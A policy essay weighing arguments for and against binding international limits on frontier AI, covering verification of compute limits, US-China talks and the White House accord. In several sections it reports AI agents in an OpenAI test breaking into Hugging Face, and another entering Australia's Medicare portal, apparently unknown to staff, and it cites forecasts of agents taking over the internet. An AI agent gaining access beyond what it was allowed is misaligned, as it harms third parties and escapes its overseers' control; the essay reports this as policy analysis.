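Trump was blunter, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he would have the Justice Department watch the technology instead. The day before the speech, he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. By 19 November he was telling Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements"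 that people must manage carefully, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

A serious argument against binding global rules is that a uniform limit would hurt the leading country most, because that country would give up a lead the others never had. American voters also could not remove an international council that regulated badly, as they can Congress. Under the MIRI draft, China could keep the ban in force after Americans had voted to end it.

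Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator repeats the check, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

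These promises apply to training as well as release, so on paper they go further than the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and breaking the promises carries no legal penalty. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

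Supporters of global rules can reply that other countries have sovereignty too. An American company's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, and an American order took Fable 5 away from users everywhere. A treaty also binds a country only if it consents, and in the United States that requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1987 Ronald Reagan agreed to let Soviet inspectors into American missile sites because American inspectors could then enter Soviet ones. If the United States stays out, it might also have no part in whatever other countries agree to do about an AI disaster.

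The sovereignty objection therefore does not show that a treaty would be bad for Americans. But no limit on frontier AI will work without the consent of the US government, which has good reason to refuse any limit that China could secretly break.

### The cost to innovation and access

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia until November, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were the best-known business opponents of a slowdown. Mediafax names both as supporters of continued rapid development after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. In a January 2026 podcast interview, Huang argued that talk of doom was frightening people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also thought that companies asking for regulation had a conflict of interest. Huang had his own conflict of interest, because he lobbied Washington to allow chip sales to China. Customers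 based there provided about 8 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to late July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

Zuckerberg made his best argument in a 2024 essay, where he wrote that developers should publish their models' weights so that more people could benefit and power would not be concentrated in a few companies. A licensing regime would threaten this practice, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. A year later, though, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

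The prediction that rules will slow innovation is hard to test. No good measurement yet exists for binding rules on frontier models, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. The most direct evidence on AI comes from Italy, whose privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. When they repeated the work with more than 36,000 programmers across Europe, they found that experienced Italians did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Even a total ban on one product therefore did small and uncertain harm, although it lasted only a month and programmers could get round it.

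Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss than the exits, because some of the apps that left probably had little value, while nobody knows which of the missing ones would have succeeded.

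Drug approval is the closest comparison for a licensing system. After Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, as the economist Sam Peltzman showed in 1973. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. Counting new drugs also leaves out the harm that regulation prevents. An American regulator had held up thalidomide over doubts about its safety, while in other countries it caused severe deformities in about 10,000 children.

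Most proposals for binding rules on frontier AI cover a few very large companies, unlike the GDPR, which covers millions of small firms. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to have it tested. Delay would cost more than the tests, particularly if approval took months, and a prohibition would cost far more than either.

Developing countries also worry about unequal access to AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Rules that are expensive to follow could widen the gap, especially if developers served small markets last. But Sierra Leone and Panama asked for global rules at the same meeting, and cash.ch lists Kenya and South Africa among the backers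 of the Norway–Finland call. They fear that a few countries and companies will decide who gets AI, which can happen without a treaty, as the Fable 5 order showed.

The cost objection is therefore strong against a ban and fairly strong against slow licensing, but little measured evidence supports it against mandatory testing and incident reports for a handful of developers.

### Concentration of power

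Regulation usually costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with revenue of $50 million spends 20 percent. The GDPR put smaller technology suppliers at a disadvantage for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

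In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main defence against catastrophic risks, and warned that drastic controls could make things much worse. In spring 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they criticised non-proliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities from most people.

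Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equally firm bottleneck. The basic techniques are well known, and models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to control those models, then paid access to the closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants such controls to say where the controls would stop. They recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

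Opponents of binding global rules would rather fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding their own software flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. For years, security researchers have used automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person can. These tools were freely available, and they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing.

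The 2026 essay concedes more than its title suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers are not held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology, and that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence. They see testing before deployment as a fairly mild measure that can give defenders time. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had concluded that "we have work to do but we're on track". The two sound less confident in the essay, and blame the slow progress on a federal government that is bad at ordinary policymaking.

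Keeping a new hacking model from attackers for a few months can protect many vulnerable systems, especially if defenders fix them quickly. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by three months. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 73 percent are still vulnerable when attackers get the model. If defenders fix 30 percent a month, only 34 percent are, so the same delay protects more than twice as many systems. These invented figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, but they also show that restriction and resilience work better together than either does alone.

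Resilience is also a better answer to criminals than to loss of control. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a technology company that should be better defended than a neglected rural hospital. Derek Thompson, the journalist whom the 2026 essay answers, thinks that dangers that surprise even developers justify extraordinary government action. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects so far do not show that AI is like earlier technologies, though it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, a limit that opponents of regulation tend to ignore.

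Power is also concentrating without global rules. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. President Macron wants countries to respond by pooling money and computing power to build an open frontier model together (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*), but the MIRI treaty would forbid this.

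Drafters can exempt small firms, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, but they cannot as easily remove the danger that officials will use licences to reward friends. The objection that rules concentrate power is strongest against the MIRI draft, which would give two governments control over training and research. It applies much less to a duty to report incidents, which leaves everyone free to build AI systems.

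### Speed and the laws that already exist

Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, wants tighter control of companies and thinks treaty talks let them avoid responsibility. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event", 2026), he argues that apocalyptic warnings hide who is responsible, and says nobody would blame a nuclear weapon for getting out of control. He quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who points out that an AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant.

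Spielkamp wants governments to enforce the EU's existing AI rules and the laws against hacking, and to make developers liable for damage. He thinks reckless development would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. American prosecutors have threatened activists with long sentences for computer crimes, but in mid-September he saw no sign that anyone at OpenAI faced a similar threat.

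Treaties can be slow. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before finishing it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. The nuclear notification convention that followed Chernobyl was an exception.

The case against binding global rules is weakest in its claim that existing law is sufficient. The main American and British hacking statutes require that someone meant to break in, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what their agents were doing. A prosecutor might find evidence that they did know, but carelessness alone would probably not be enough. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, so only a company with turnover above about €33 billion could be fined €1 billion.

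Liability law also has gaps. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026) argues that victims now face a legal vacuum and an almost impossible burden of proof. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator, but *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2026) points out that the regulator does not have to investigate or even reply. In October, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) questioned whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

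From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on defective products partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. But it compensates only individuals, and only for products that a company has put on the market. Hugging Face could have claimed nothing under this law, because it is a company and the agents that attacked it came from an internal test. It would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law.

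Spielkamp's objection is a reason not to wait for a treaty, but prosecutors can still open cases while one is being negotiated. Enforcing existing law is the faster first step in Europe and the United States, but it would do much less for Kenya, which has little power over an American developer.

### Uncertainty about what to regulate

Lawmakers often write rules for the AI they already know. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a new chapter before they adopted the Act in 2024. Training-compute thresholds have also become outdated, because since late 2024 developers have made much of their progress by letting models compute for longer when answering a question, which these thresholds don't count.

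In Techdirt, a technology policy site, Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint about the AI Act's labelling rules. Anthropic now complies by slightly biasing the words Claude chooses, so that software can recognise its text. Masnick thinks the rule addresses a threat that never really materialised and mainly burdens people who use the tools properly. This is one commentator's judgement, but a useful warning about writing a rule before anyone has seen the harm.

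The forecasts in circulation in 2026 would support very different rules.

| Forecast | Event | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | A group of AI agents could take over the internet | 6 to 12 months |
| Yoshua Bengio, September 2025 | AI could surpass most people at most intellectual tasks | 5 to 10 years, if trends continue |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
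| Same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades |

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. But in one survey, the same group of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two fairly similar events. The earlier of those dates, 2047, had been 2060 in a survey a year before. Few people would want to base a permanent legal limit on such evidence.

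Uncertainty can also be a reason to act early, as the precautionary principle holds. Bengio told the Security Council that governments should plan for a loss of control even if the probability is small (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves regard reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, and compulsory incident reports would reduce it whichever forecast is right.

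A treaty can let its members update the details. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new text, though adding a chemical still requires ratification. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure for its thresholds, but states would have to trust whoever changed the numbers. Drafters could reasonably set duties to report and test now, but they have much less basis for a fixed compute ceiling meant to last decades.

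### Which objections apply to voluntary cooperation

The sovereignty objection should not apply to a voluntary agreement, which takes no legal power from any country, but the Trump administration still objects when the UN is involved. It even opposed the UN's Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would also press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

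Washington is more willing to cooperate when it can choose its partners. In November it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine countries, including Britain, Japan and India. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Washington was also discussing ways for the United States and China to warn each other about safety problems.

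The cost objection mostly doesn't apply to a voluntary code, because companies can refuse to take part. It still applies if governments make participation a condition of market access, as Macron suggests for the Paris principles. Uncertainty also matters less, because the parties can rewrite the code at their next meeting.

Concentration remains a problem and could get worse. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices. If six large firms write the standards that customers and insurers later expect everyone to follow, they can disadvantage smaller rivals without any law. A public body would at least have to explain its choices to outsiders.

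Spielkamp's complaint about delay applies less to voluntary agreements, which can be reached in weeks, but his complaint about sufficiency applies more because companies can't be taken to court for breaking them. Britain will have to deal with both problems when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that Andy Burnham wants a pact on common AI standards in time for the Manchester summit in 2027. Officials have not decided what form it would take, and Burnham is likely to begin with private talks because the Trump administration resists international regulation.

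## Whether limits can be verified and whether the United States and China would accept them

A government that limits its own AI developers will want to know that its rivals are limiting theirs. Whether it can check depends on what the agreement covers. Training a frontier model takes so much hardware and electricity that it is hard to hide, but a better training method is easier to keep secret because it can fit in a few pages of notes.

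### What outsiders can see

An H100, the Nvidia chip that the MIRI treaty draft uses as its unit, draws about 700 watts, and supporting equipment and cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and grid operators know who asks for that much power. Chip sales leave records too, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

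Small chip clusters, finished models and research on algorithms are much harder to spot. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, use about as much power as three home chargers for electric cars. A finished model is a file, and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Research on algorithms may need only a few people and modest experiments, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments watch the researchers instead of the machines. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

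Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, but they probably could not verify that nobody is working on better algorithms or that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Under the MIRI scheme, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, data on power use and inspections at short notice. These methods work much better in combination. Critics argue that existing chips hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000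 would be enough to train a frontier model, though running them together would use a noticeable amount of power.

No government or international body appears to keep a full register of AI chips. The United States comes closest, because exporters need licences to sell the best chips to many countries, but a licence doesn't show where a chip goes after its first buyer resells it. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Nvidia was under scrutiny in November over the alleged smuggling of its top chips to China. A treaty register would need to track chips more reliably than US licences do, and also cover the chips that China makes for itself.

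Software can help locate a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Nvidia has developed an optional location service, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks do not show what a chip is doing, and they depend on the owner's cooperation. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to update a chip's built-in software.

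Checking what chips do is harder. Inspectors would first want to know whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. In traditional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, which produces much more traffic between them than running a finished model does. The difference has become less clear as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing then goes into the attempts, which look a lot like ordinary use.

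In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that some of the technology still needed to be built or stress-tested. The MIRI draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls.

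Resident inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, as the MIRI researchers acknowledge. To reduce this risk, the data centre could record its work, and a sealed computer could rerun random samples and report only whether the work was legal. This would solve much of the problem, but both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, and no two rivals have tried this method on frontier AI.

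| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Export licences and sales records | Who first bought a chip | In use, with gaps |
| International chip register | Who holds each chip | Proposed |
| Location checks | The greatest possible distance between a chip and a known server | Early versions exist |
| Resident inspectors | Whether the hardware and records match what the owner declared | Used for missiles and nuclear material, but not for AI |
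| Devices that monitor chip use | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Research |
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects and banned research | Exist in some places, for reports to domestic authorities |

### Protecting the people who talk

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If 500 people work on one and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Over three years, it is 95 percent.

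This calculation assumes that employees decide independently and can safely report what they know. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, and European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025. These laws protect people who report to their own authorities, but an American or Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could be prosecuted for espionage, and in China would probably face a very long sentence. A treaty would need to make such reports lawful and offer the engineer's family refuge. Even then, people who believe in a project or fear the consequences of reporting it may keep quiet for years.

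### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ operations after *t* years.

| Years from now | Threefold yearly gain | Sixteenfold yearly gain |
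|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
| 2 | 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ |

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in about four years a model as capable as the best that the MIRI draft would now allow would need fewer than 10²² operations and so escape monitoring altogether. If training becomes sixteen times as efficient each year, this would take about 20 months. A small unregistered cluster also becomes more dangerous. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would need five years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. After two years of progress, they could train an equally capable model in about seven months at the slower rate, or one week at the faster one.

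Progress is uneven. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors would have little warning of another jump like that. However, these averages may exaggerate what a small cluster can gain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the previous decade's improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the supposed gains. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. If that continues, large companies, which inspectors can see, will benefit most from better algorithms.

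A treaty could lower its limits as methods improve. Its technical body could measure each year how much computing it takes to match a fixed older model, and cut the thresholds accordingly. If each cut required agreement between Washington and Beijing, either could block it, and the limit would become less effective every year. Neither could block a cut alone if the limits fell automatically unless both agreed to keep them.

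Lower limits also bring more people under inspection. To give the same protection as today, the unregistered allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single chip after two and a half years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or after one year if they became sixteen times as efficient. Soon after that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well, but such research is among the hardest things to verify. A compute limit can work for some years, but it's unlikely to hold for decades unless progress in algorithms slows for some other reason.

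### What arms control has managed

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making fissile material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the treaty's inspectors regularly visited sites that Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings close to those they were inspecting. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, which most states have since accepted. In North Korea, inspectors did notice in 1992 that the plutonium did not match the government's account. Other countries therefore had more than a decade of warning, but they failed to stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing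 a bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. His case shows that a single insider can be very valuable, but also that the calculation about 500 employees is optimistic. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. American AI developers could make the same objections.

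The best precedent for verification between rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which US intelligence had detected, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

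A limit on large training runs has something in common with the missile treaty, since both concern big, expensive objects that come from few factories. But a banned missile was itself a violation, whereas a data centre would be legal, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner was using it for, as they do at a uranium enrichment plant. A ban on AI research would be much more like the biological convention. Of the MIRI draft's two main restrictions, the limit on computing is therefore far more credible than the limit on research.

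### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | Text or agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive AI | Refused | Signed |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, at a summit in Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| September 2026 | Norway–Finland call, first list | Absent | Absent |
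| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents, and a regular dialogue | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed, according to its treasury secretary | No written confirmation |

The incident channel, the dialogue and the understanding on military decisions matter most, because the two governments dealt directly with each other on them. China's Commerce Ministry said their first dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. A few days later, Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American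 one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

The United States and China had not finished their alert channel when Bessent spoke about it on 11 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no starting date and did not explain how the alerts would work. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which could eventually help them agree on common tests.

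In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to handle the messages. The US federal government has not met the first condition, since the reporting laws for frontier developers come from states such as California. Triolo thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not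 Chan's.

A warning would be most valuable when one country's AI agents break into the other's systems by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A phone call wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident, but an early call would be more convincing than an explanation given after the victim had traced the source. The caller could also share technical details that help the victim stop the break-in.

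Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first wording is much broader, since it would include the many small decisions that an air-defence system makes faster than a person can. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans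 in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since a software update could remove the human from the process overnight. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments confirmed in writing.

A second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Neither government appears to have published results by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Because the AI talks are held within the trade talks, they have senior leaders and regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal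 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What China proposes

China has published more plans for global AI governance than the United States. In October 2023 Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI and a larger role for the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and his government published an action plan that covered safety testing, common standards and open-source models.

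China's proposals for global AI governance appeal to countries that fear being left out, and they suit Chinese companies, which publish many of their models and would like others to adopt them. In the proposals, China also criticises efforts to keep technology from other countries, which is its main complaint about American chip controls. None of the proposals would give foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres or limit training. China's support for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a verified limit on its own developers.

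China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the late 1990s, but it has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal while the American and Russian arsenals are much larger. Beijing may see AI the same way and reject any limit that would keep it in second place.

### Why both might refuse

The United States has the opposite worry. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each country's objections would depend on the type of limit. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead, so China would object. A low ceiling for everyone, as in the MIRI draft, would erase the lead, so the United States would object more.

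Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Chan saw one advantage in American confidence, because a president who believes he is winning is freer to talk. But he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

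The experts are probably right about the next year or two, but governments can change their views of their interests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months. An AI accident that frightened both governments could have a similar effect, but they would need verification methods that were ready to use, and several are still being researched. The two countries could fund that research now without agreeing to any limit.

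### What a coalition could do without them

Other governments can act before the United States and China do. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The threat would be strongest if the EU joined, as with Macron's plan for the Paris principles. It would have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their model weights, because people can download a model without the company selling anything.

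Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it, because its hospitals and businesses would lose tools that their competitors keep. The United States could retaliate, too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies. The Supreme Court has since barred him from imposing tariffs under the emergency law he had been using, but he can still use other trade laws and restrict chip exports.

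In theory, a coalition could control the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of them, and South Korea and Japan supply essential memory and materials. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. These suppliers could join the United States in denying chips to China, as they partly do already, but they are very unlikely to deny them to American companies.

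The latest American export rule shows that the United States is in a stronger position than Singapore, whose prime minister signed the Norway–Finland call in September. Since 19 November, exporters have needed an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

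American control of chips may not last, either. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was building its own industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States can use chip supply as leverage for some years, but that leverage will shrink as China catches up.

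Burnham's circle hopes that middle-sized countries can achieve something together. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something close to a coalition of the willing, according to enikos.gr, which compares the idea with the coalition for Ukraine that has moved slowly for almost two years. Such a group may be most useful if it tests verification on itself. From 2007, Britain and Norway, which has never had nuclear weapons, worked on ways to confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Norway and its partners could do the same for AI by opening some of their data centres to one another's inspectors. This would show whether the methods work and how many secrets they expose, though it would not restrain OpenAI or DeepSeek.

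### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without any agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Since every leader would expect this, none would try. The paper also recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

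Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to deter rivals with the threat of sabotage needs no trust and no approval from an international body. It might even encourage a treaty, because a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to let others check its work. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power waits until it has been attacked, and its rival knows it could still strike back. Under this plan, a country must attack before it has suffered any harm, based on what it believes about a rival's computers.

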